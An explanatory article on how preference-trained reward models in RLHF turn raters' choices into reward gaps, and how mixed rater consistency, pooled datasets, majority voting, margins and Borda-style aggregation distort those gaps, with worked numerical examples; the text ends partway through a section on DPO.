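# How mixed raters and datasets distort the reward gaps of preference-trained reward models

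## How a reward model turns choices into reward gaps

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Companies that build chat assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick which of two answers they prefer. A company collects many thousands of these choices from paid workers, users, or AI judges (language models that choose in place of people), fits a reward model to them, and then trains the assistant to give responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

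Since the scores come from comparisons, only the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, has a clear meaning. A gap can be large because raters find one response much better than the other, or because they choose carefully and seldom pick the worse response by accident. This ambiguity matters mainly when different kinds of raters label different prompts. The labels behind a reward model often come from several crowds, firms and AI judges, and developers commonly pool them, fitting one reward model to all the labels without recording who gave which. Gaps from different prompts, subjects or groups of people can then be on different scales within one model.

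### From pairs of responses to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual stages of training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is often no single correct answer, so in the next stage people compare answers instead of writing them.

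*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some tasks they chose the more helpful and honest response, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harm.

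To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs next-word probabilities, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single score. They link scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before language models existed. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win probability of A, meaning the chance that a rater drawn from the group in question prefers A to B, is

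P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of the choice,

gap = log( P / (1 − P) ),

with the natural logarithm. Every calculation below uses one or other of these two lines.

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

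loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log( 1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ).

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives both expressions and shows that they are the same. Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 75 choose A. Each vote for A pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the win probability that the reward model currently gives A, and each vote for B pushes it down in proportion to P. The gap stops changing when 75 × (1 − P) equals 25 × P, which happens at P = 75%, a gap of 1.10. If all 100 raters choose A, every vote pushes the gap up, so no finite gap minimises the loss. The length of training then determines how large the gap becomes, and Lambert describes a single pass through the data as common practice.

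No reward model is trained on 100 votes for every pair, though. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranks chat systems using the same formula. The leaderboard had 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per system on average. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in one comparison, so the network has to estimate a win probability from single votes on many similar prompts. A flexible network approaches the gaps computed in this section when it has plenty of such votes.

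Bai and colleagues checked whether the gaps of real reward models behave like log-odds by comparing the size of the gap with how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the observed rates were very close to the Bradley–Terry curve. Bai and colleagues added the condition that the probabilities hold for people like their crowdworkers and for responses like those in the training data.

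In the last stage, developers train the assistant to raise its expected score while a penalty holds it near a reference policy, the language model as it stood before reward training. The quantity to maximise is

average score of the responses − λ × departure from the reference policy,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and the departure is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

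### Why only the gap counts

Add 5 to the scores of both responses to a prompt and nothing in the training of the reward model changes, because

(r(A) + 5) − (r(B) + 5) = r(A) − r(B).

Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the win probability, so it doesn't change the loss on any label. The constant can be any number and can differ between prompts, so the choices cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

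The constant drops out of the last stage too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective. It assigns each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(score/λ). Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each response's weight by the same e^(c/λ), which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/λ), so both the sign and the size of the gap affect how far the assistant moves.

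This result concerns the ideal end point of training, but *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that the individual updates of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for this stage, depend on the constant. Constants also matter when comparing scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the score levels carried some information about quality in these models, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain them.

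Unlike shifting every score by the same amount, multiplying the scores changes the win probabilities. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1.10 into 2.20, which raises the win probability from 75% to 90%. The data therefore fix the scale of the gaps, but what that scale measures remains an open question.

### Adding the raters' consistency

The plain formula treats every rater alike. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and they describe the usual way to allow for this, a factor that multiplies the gap. Call the factor consistency and write it β. Call the true difference in quality, as the rater would feel it without any random error, the preference strength s. Then

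log-odds of choosing the better response = β × s.

A rater with a very high β almost always picks the response they prefer, while at β = 0 the choices are coin flips. Some papers instead use a noise scale, 1/β, which divides the gap. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on adapting models to individual users, includes such a divisor because its scores can differ by at most 1, which would otherwise cap the predicted win probability at 73%. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version with one factor per rater, which can be negative for a rater who systematically reports the opposite of the shared ranking.

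Two groups of raters may agree that a pair of responses has a true preference strength of 1 but differ in how consistently they choose the better one. If one group has consistency 2, its log-odds are 2 × 1 = 2, and its members choose the better response 88% of the time. If the other group has consistency 0.5, perhaps because its members are poorly paid and read quickly, its log-odds are 0.5 and they choose the better response 62% of the time.

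Training a separate reward model on each group with the ordinary loss, which has no β, gives learned gaps of 2 and 0.5. One gap is four times the other, although the raters hold the same opinion with the same strength. Sun and colleagues note more generally that the noise term can be absorbed into the scores. The same thing happens inside a single reward model if the careful group labelled the programming prompts and the hurried group labelled the medical ones. The model can tell programming from medicine from the prompt, so it learns gaps near 2 for programming and near 0.5 for medicine. Anyone who reads the gaps as strength of preference will wrongly conclude that people care four times as much about the quality of code as about the quality of medical answers.

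Using one factor per rater is a simplification. Liu and colleagues observe that the same person may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompts than on others, and they cite models in which consistency varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

### Mixing two groups on the same prompt

Suppose instead that both groups label the same prompts and each supplies half of the labels. The reward model has no information about which group gave each label, so it fits the pooled rate at which the better response wins, (88.1% + 62.2%) / 2 = 75.2%. The log-odds of that rate give a reward gap of 1.11. Pooling therefore hides the difference between the groups and also produces a gap smaller than 1.25, the average of their separate gaps.

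The pooled gap is smaller than the average of the two groups' gaps because pooling averages the raters' choices, and so their win probabilities, before converting the result into a gap. The curve that links the two flattens as the gap grows. At the average gap of 1.25, the win probability is 77.7%. Raising the gap to the careful group's 2 adds about 10 percentage points, while lowering it by the same amount to the hurried group's 0.5 subtracts more than 15. The hurried raters therefore lower the average win probability by more than the careful raters raise it, and the pooled win probability falls below 77.7%.

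The shortfall is modest at strength 1 but grows with the strength of the preference. If the true strength is 2, the same half-and-half mix gives a gap of 1.79, where the average would be 2.5. At strength 3 it gives 2.28, against an average of 3.75. Doubling the preference strength does not double the pooled gap, so no single value of β describes the mixture. If half of all labels are coin flips, the better response cannot win more than 75% of the time, so the pooled gap cannot exceed 1.10, however strong the other raters' preferences are and however carefully they choose. Even if only 10% of labels are coin flips, the gap cannot exceed 2.94.

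*PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for each rater, says that such pooling fits an average rater who matches no individual. Here, the pooled model predicts 75% for everyone, which is too low for the careful group and too high for the hurried one.

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data together was slightly under-confident, meaning that the higher-scoring response won somewhat more often than the reward gap implied. The helpfulness-only model did not have this problem. Pooling raters does not obviously explain the difference, because a pooled fit should match the win rate of the pooled data, and Bai and colleagues measured calibration on the same mixture they trained on. The two datasets also involved different tasks, so the finding is better taken as a sign that mixing datasets can disturb the reward scale than as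 a measurement of mixed consistency.

### Three groups of raters behind one gap

A win probability of 75% and a gap of 1.10 can arise in different ways. Careful raters may be comparing two sound summaries, one a little clearer than the other. Careless raters may be comparing a correct medical answer with a dangerous one. Or the raters may be careful and certain but disagree about values, such as whether an assistant should take a side on a moral question. In that case, three quarters of them want one response, a quarter want the other, and each person would give the same answer every time.

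| Raters | Consistency | Preference strength | Choose response A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, mild preference | 2 | 0.55 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Careless, strong preference | 0.5 | 2.20 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Firmly split over values | very high | strong, in opposite directions | 75% | 1.10 |

The labels look the same in all three cases, with three quarters of the votes for A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group do not determine the distribution of preferences behind them. The Bradley–Terry formula does not settle the question either, because different assumptions lead to it. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each rater has a fixed personal bias and always answers the same way, so the only randomness is in who gets the question. They add that randomness in the act of choosing leads to the same formula. The first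 assumption fits a firm split over values, and the second fits careless choosing.

A developer would want the assistant to avoid the dangerous medical answer nearly always, could tolerate the slightly clumsier summary, and might not want it to settle the moral question by majority at all. But the reward gap is 1.10 in all three cases, so the assistant has the same incentive to choose the preferred answer.

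Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons from the company's data. This is close to the 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²) expected from two independent raters who each choose A with probability 75%. All three groups in the table have this expected agreement rate. The match is rough, since real pairs vary in difficulty and the researchers and crowdworkers were different populations. A rate of 63% could reflect close calls, inattention or different ideas of what "helpful" means, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

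### Label processing also sets the scale

Dataset preparation also changes the reward gaps. Developers commonly ask three raters about each pair and keep only the majority choice. If each rater independently chooses A with probability 75%, the majority chooses A when all three do (0.75³ = 42.2%) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%). The majority label is therefore A 84% of the time, which raises the learned gap from 1.10 to 1.69 even though the raters' preferences are the same. If the developer kept the three votes as separate labels, the gap would stay at 1.10.

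Majority voting also stretches large gaps by a larger factor than small ones. For the careful group in the earlier example, it turns 88% into 96% and a gap of 2 into 3.20, a factor of 1.6. For the hurried group, it turns 62% into 68% and a gap of 0.5 into 0.75, a factor of 1.5. For very large gaps, the factor approaches 2. A developer who merges a majority-voted dataset with one that has a single vote per pair is therefore mixing two reward scales, even if the same people labelled both, and no single multiplier will convert one scale to the other.

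Filtering has a similar effect. Bai and colleagues let workers state how strongly they preferred a response, then discarded comparisons with the weakest grade of preference. Suppose that 75 of 100 raters choose A and 25 choose B, with 15 of the votes for A and 10 of the votes for B in the weakest grade. Discarding those votes leaves 60 against 15, which raises A's win probability from 75% to 80% and the gap from 1.10 to 1.39. The gap grows whenever the hesitant votes split more evenly than the confident ones, as one would usually expect.

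Apart from that filter, Bai and colleagues ignored the stated strength of each preference and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that almost everyone does the same, reducing graded judgments to a chosen and a rejected response before training. The strength that raters reported then affects the reward model only indirectly, through how often they choose each side.

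Some developers have put the grades back in through the loss. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes how Meta did this for its language model Llama 2. Meta subtracted a preset amount, called a margin, from the gap inside the loss, so the chosen response had to lead by more to reach the same loss. The margin was larger for pairs with a stronger stated preference. If a rater gives the chosen response 5 points and the rejected one 2, the margin could be 3. Adding a margin changes the scale again. With 75 votes against 25 and a margin of 1 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.78 instead of 1.10, and the formula no longer converts that gap into the observed 75%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements as the models grew.

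## The view that reward gaps should show how far raters agree

When 75 raters out of 100 choose A, the learned gap is 1.10, whether the raters were careful, careless or split over values. On one view this is not a defect, because a pooled reward model should predict how a population would vote between two responses, and that gap is correct for any pair that divides people three to one. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines the intended output of a reward model as the fraction of users who prefer one response to the other.

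### The case for counting votes

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when people who understand a task keep disagreeing about an item, it has no single correct label. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should therefore learn the distribution of their votes. They trained small networks on sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs, with about 7 to 100 labels per item. Networks trained on the full distribution came 32% closer to it, on average, than networks trained on the majority label. That result is almost guaranteed, because the first group was trained to match the distribution. Accuracy on the majority label is stronger evidence for the method, since it was level on two datasets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third. None of these networks was a reward model, but *AI of the People, by the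 People, for the People* (2026) recommends the same kind of target where preferences are subjective and disagreement can be legitimate.

For a single pair of responses, ordinary Bradley–Terry training already pushes the reward gap toward showing how far raters agree, as long as the developer keeps every vote instead of only the majority choice.

Counting votes also gives every rater the same weight, so nobody has to decide whether one person's dislike is stronger than another's liking. Anyone can test the resulting gaps by collecting new votes and comparing them with the predicted win probabilities, whereas a claim about how much people care is much harder to check.

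Training then multiplies the assistant's odds between two responses by e^(gap/λ), so a larger gap moves it further. With a penalty weight of λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, a pair that splits raters 75 to 25 ends at odds of 3 to 1, matching the vote. A pair that splits them 95 to 5 ends at 19 to 1. On this view that is the right behaviour, since the assistant moves less where people are divided.

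How much less depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the 75 to 25 split gives odds of about 59,000 to 1, and even a 60 to 40 split gives 58 to 1. A weak penalty can therefore produce extreme odds even when the gaps are correct. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) also aim to match the vote share in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They accept that developers can adjust a single score to favour the majority less, but think it may still hide real differences of opinion, so they train several reward models instead.

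### What pooled training computes

A response usually has many possible rivals, and one score has to serve against all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what training on pooled votes then produces. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a random slip. Their theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score it likes. A small penalty on squared scores ensures that the loss has a minimum. Under these assumptions,

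r(A) > r(B) exactly when Borda(A) > Borda(B),

where Borda(A) is the average chance that a rater prefers A to another response in the set. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century.

The proof is short if one leaves out the penalty on squared scores, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) does. At the minimum of the loss, nudging any one score up or down changes nothing to first order. For every response, this condition works out as

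average win probability the model predicts for A = average share of votes A wins.

The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side depends only on r(A) and the fixed list of all the rewards, and it rises with r(A). So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, restate the theorem for one prompt at a time and let the rivals come from any stated distribution, so a rival that appears twice as often counts twice as much. They require that the true vote shares are known, that each response has its own free score, and that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. They trace the underlying equality to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Most early versions assumed that the vote shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The modern theorem drops that assumption, so it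 covers mixed raters.

Real reward models don't meet the Borda theorem's requirement that each response's score can be set freely. A neural network scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Later work extended the result to richer models. The Borda theorem therefore describes the target of training when scores are unrestricted, and a trained network may not reach it.

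### A worked example

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that can be restated with 100 raters and three responses. Sixty raters rank the responses A, B, C. Thirty rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, B, A. Each rater is consistent. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10.

On average against the other two responses, A wins 60% of votes, B wins (40 + 90) / 2 = 65%, and C wins (40 + 10) / 2 = 25%. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response as tying with itself, which gives 57%, 60% and 33% and the same order.) B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to both B and C. The best-fitting scores have the following gaps.

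| Pair | Votes | Gap matching that vote alone | Gap after joint training | Predicted vote for the response named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 0.41 | −0.15 | 46% |
| A against C | 60–40 | 0.41 | 1.03 | 74% |
| B against C | 90–10 | 2.20 | 1.17 | 76% |

This is a problem for the view that the gap forecasts the vote. The predictions are right on average for each response (A's 46% and 74% average to its actual 60%), but they are wrong by about 14 percentage points on every pair. The errors arise because gaps must add up. If A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 2.20, then A must lead C by 2.60, which would need 93% of raters to prefer A to C. That is impossible because forty raters put A last. The gap is therefore the log-odds of the vote only for an isolated pair, or for a population whose votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Otherwise we can defend only the weaker claim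 that a pooled reward model orders responses by their average share of the vote.

Keeping only the majority choice on each pair would reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note in the survey that majority labels switch the voting rule behind Bradley–Terry training to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward with the same 100 raters.

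### Asking for smaller gaps on divided pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their argument on what raters disagree about. They examined the datasets MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Even after they excluded pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

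They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a user who had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of the samples, respectively, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%.

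Zhang and colleagues conclude that, if such disagreements are mostly matters of taste, a good reward model should put a large gap between two responses only where raters agree. Where raters are divided, it should score the responses as tied or give the favourite a smaller lead. A model that strongly favours one side trains an assistant that suits one kind of user. They report that the standard reward models they tested did not distinguish well between the two kinds of pair.

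Where several people have voted on each pair, a developer can train on the vote shares directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does so on four public datasets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs, alongside models trained on majority labels. Most datasets, however, hold one person's choice per pair, and nothing in a lone vote marks the pair as divisive. Padmakumar and colleagues fill the hole with an AI judge. For each training pair they sampled ten votes from Meta's Llama-3 70B, with enough randomness to imitate a varied group. They turned the votes into a margin,

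margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight against two and 0 for an even split. The margin enters the loss as it did in Llama 2:

loss = log( 1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)) ).

The chosen response is still the one the original human rater picked. Padmakumar and colleagues call this regularisation, an extra term that steers the fit away from conclusions the data can't support.

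They trained a small reward model, DeBERTa-V3, on four datasets with and without the margin. They tested it on 25 pairs from each of six datasets, including two not used in training, and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response. With the margin, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 pairs with one correct answer. The correlation rose most on the two datasets not used in training, from 0.38 to 0.49, and fell slightly on two of the four training datasets.

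The direction of the result is encouraging, but the test is small. With 106 pairs, a correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is as large as the gain, though scoring both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The target for both models was also three people's guess about other people's votes. Padmakumar and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for a varied population, and they present the method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford more human labels.

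The formula also has odd consequences. Suppose that a model is trained on plenty of human votes and that the AI judge's votes split in the same proportions. Without the margin, splits of 60, 75 and 90% give reward gaps of 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. With it, they give 0.45, 1.40 and 2.91. The margin widens the gaps more on pairs where raters agree, but it never narrows them on divided pairs, and the gaps no longer equal the log-odds of the votes. The margin also doesn't depend on which side the AI judge took. If the human rater chose A and all ten AI votes went to B, the margin is 1 and training pushes hardest towards the human's choice.

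### Does Borda scoring favour inoffensive responses?

In the worked example, B wins because nobody ranks it last. Sixty raters rank A first, and the other forty rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey the standard complaint that a rule rewarding broad acceptability can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The defence is that an assistant with one answer for everybody has good reason to pick the answer nobody ranks last. That is persuasive for a question about a medical symptom or a contested law, but much less so for a poem. When tastes differ, it makes sense to write different poems for different people, and a single set of scores can't produce that. Borda scores also don't reflect how much the forty mind, and people who want gaps to measure preference strength object to this.

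Preference votes also don't record whether people find the losing response acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval. If only the top response for each prompt were kept, responses in the first position would win 57 prompts, those in the second 36 and those in the third 14. But responses in those positions had majority approval on 79, 80 and 73 prompts.

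Chua and colleagues interpret the pattern as coexisting cultural frames. That explanation is not needed for the 79%, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent approvals at that rate would produce two or more majority-approved responses on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that most of the losing responses were acceptable to most judges, which is evidence against keeping only the winner. It is weaker evidence against using vote shares, which leave a close loser with a small gap, though a vote can still split 90 to 10 between two responses that everyone would accept.

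### Does the result depend on which responses the raters compare?

The reward gap between two responses depends on which other responses the raters compare, and in the example this reverses its sign. If the raters compare only A and B, A leads by 0.41. If they also compare C, B leads by 0.15. If they also compare a slightly reworded copy of C, with every pair compared equally often, B leads by 0.46. The raters' preferences between A and B are the same in all three cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows this dependence by writing the Borda score as an average weighted by how often each competing response is sampled. Language models frequently produce near-copies, so the weights often reflect how a developer happened to generate responses.

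Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight in the loss to responses that resemble many others. They prove that near-copies then have little effect on the scores. In the example, counting each version of C at half weight brings B's lead back to 0.15. The reweighting does not settle whether C should have been among the rivals, and someone has to choose how to measure similarity. A defender can answer that the natural rivals are the responses the assistant would otherwise have given. The Borda score then measures the chance of improving on the assistant's usual answer. But the usual answer changes during training, and datasets merged from several sources contain rivals from many assistants.

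The rivals also give raters a reason to misstate their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the sixty supporters of A all claimed to prefer C to B, B's share against C would fall from 90% to 30% and its average from 65% to 35%. C would average 55%, and A would have the highest average, at 60%. Paid workers who see one pair and move on have little to gain from this, but organised users of a public product might benefit.

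### Should a careless vote count like a considered one?

Vote counting gives hurried ratings the same weight as careful ones. Statisticians have long had models that weight them differently. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several that estimate a consistency factor for each rater and give less weight to inconsistent raters.

Defenders of this view can reply that most disagreement does not come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes in the responses, which an inattentive rater might miss, explained only 14% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a difference in taste to explain a disagreement will usually find one. The categories also can't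 show whether a rater would make the same choice again.

A better reply is that evenly spread carelessness doesn't change the order. If a fifth of the labels on every pair were coin flips, the averages of 60, 65 and 25% would become 58, 62 and 30%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that if random error has the same distribution for every response, the learned order matches the order of average preference strength. Uneven carelessness can change the order. Suppose a hurried crowd labelled all the comparisons of B with C and no others, and half of its labels were coin flips. B's share against C would drop from 90% to 70%, and its average would drop to 55%, below A's 60%, even though the careless labels were on a pair that doesn't include A.

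Defenders of vote counting rightly object that weighting raters by consistency removes considered dissent along with careless votes. These models measure a rater's consistency by how well the rater's choices fit a ranking that all raters supposedly share. If the shared ranking is A, B, C, the ten people who rank the responses C, B, A look like the worst raters in the pool, however carefully they voted.

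## The view that reward gaps should show how strongly raters prefer

The careful and hurried groups in the earlier example held the same opinion equally strongly, yet reward models trained on them separately learned gaps of 2 and 0.5. People who want gaps to measure preference strength consider this difference a measurement error that developers should remove. Dividing each gap by the group's consistency gives 1 for both (2 / 2 and 0.5 / 0.5), which is the strength both groups felt.

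The practical argument is that training raises the assistant's average score, which depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their signs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a choice between a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and a safe one that is always mediocre. Suppose that a bold answer about medication is correct nine times in ten and dangerous otherwise. If 95% of raters prefer the correct bold answer to a cautious one, and 95% prefer the cautious answer to the dangerous one, the vote-based gaps are 2.94 in each direction. Bold answers then average 0.9 × 2.94 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about 2.4, more than cautious ones, so training makes the assistant bolder. But if the raters' strengths of preference are 1 for the extra usefulness and 20 for the danger, bold answers average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 relative to cautious ones, and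 the assistant should be cautious.

Preference strengths also give information about pairs that nobody compared. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C.

### A minority with strong preferences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 1 unit and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10. If each rater votes for the response they prefer, the learned gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. But the average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which favours B.

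The 0.41 gap assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer. If they have a consistency of 1 instead, the sixty who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the forty who prefer B almost always choose B. A then gets 43.9% of the votes, and the gap favours B by 0.25. The results below cover the whole range of consistency, with every rater equally consistent.

| Consistency | Votes for A | Learned gap | Gap divided by consistency |
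|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60.0% | A by 0.41 | close to 0 |
| 2 | 52.8% | A by 0.11 | A by 0.06 |
| 1 | 43.9% | B by 0.25 | B by 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | B by 0.31 | B by 3.12 |
| 0.01 | 49.2% | B by 0.03 | B by 3.40 |

Preference strength affects the votes only through mistakes. People with weak preferences make mistakes more often than people with strong ones, and the size of that difference shows how strong the preferences are. Raters who never make mistakes vote the same way whether their preference has a strength of 1 or 10. Dividing by consistency therefore recovers the average strength of a divided group only when the raters are very noisy, and then the split is so close to even that a developer needs about 14,000 votes to be reasonably sure that B is ahead. When careful raters disagree, the developer needs other evidence to estimate how strong their preferences are.

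### Can anyone compare strengths between people?

But the 1 and the 10 may not be in the same unit. Economists have long disputed whether one person's preference can meaningfully be called ten times as strong as another's, and votes cannot settle the matter. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying the strengths and the noise scale by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. They make the point about prompts, but the same algebra applies to people. Someone with a strength of 10 and a noise scale of 10 has the same choice probabilities as someone with a strength of 1 and a noise scale of 1.

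The answer in the example depends on how the two groups' units compare. If one unit for the forty is worth x units for the sixty, the average strength is 0.6 − 4x, so A leads whenever x is below 0.15. If we instead rescale every rater so that the preference on this pair counts as 1, A leads by 0.2, which is the same result as counting votes.

Those who want reward gaps to show preference strength can answer that vote counting also weighs people's preferences against each other, by treating them all as equally strong. They can add that some comparisons between people are easy, since few would doubt that a patient who might take the wrong dose has more at stake than a reader who likes bullet points. A rater can also compare two of her own preferences without comparing herself to anyone else, and several of the methods below use this.

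The objection is still serious, and it also applies to the simple correction. Dividing by consistency requires already knowing whether a group's gaps are small because its raters are careless or because their preferences are weak.

### Consistency that varies by rater, context or comparison

The simplest correction gives each rater a consistency factor and fits these factors together with the preference strengths. If the careful and hurried groups label the same pairs, their log-odds of 2 and 0.5 imply that the careful group is four times as consistent. The labels don't determine the overall scale, so the developer sets it by convention. For example, if the two factors must multiply to 1, they are 2 and 0.5, and the preference strength is 1. If the groups label different prompts, the factor of four could equally come from the prompts. When each rater has few labels, developers usually pull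 the raters' factors towards the group average.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) list earlier models in which consistency depends on the rater's expertise, the form of the feedback or the difficulty of the task. They object that lowering consistency on a difficult prompt discounts everyone who answered it, including the people who got it right. Their own method sets consistency separately for each comparison, using the response the rater chose.

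Their motivating case is a puzzle by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is systematic, so collecting more votes will not average it away.

An AI judge reads the prompt, the responses and the choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects such a bias. The consistency is then

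β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. Taking θ = 0.5 and k = 10 for illustration, a D of 0.1 gives a consistency of 0.98 and a D of 0.9 gives 0.02. A few sound votes can then outweigh many biased ones. With three biased votes at β = 0.1 and one sound vote at β = 0.9, the biased votes push a gap of zero with a combined force of 0.15 and the sound vote pushes back with 0.45.

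Horter and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 29 cognitive biases, which they turned into pairs of one correct and one biased answer. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed consistency of 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted consistency.

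The corrections behind this large effect came from the AI judge. The correct-answer rate was over 80 points higher than the fixed-consistency model's on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point higher on the four where the judge was close to guessing. Every question also had a correct answer. Where raters differ over taste or values, lowering a rater's consistency because an AI judge flags the choice as suspicious overrules that person. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend their method only for errors that psychologists have documented experimentally.

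He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, also set one factor per comparison, for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the assistant on the choices without a separate reward model. It uses the change in the assistant's own probabilities as the score,

r(A) = λ × log( probability of A now / probability of A under the reference policy ),

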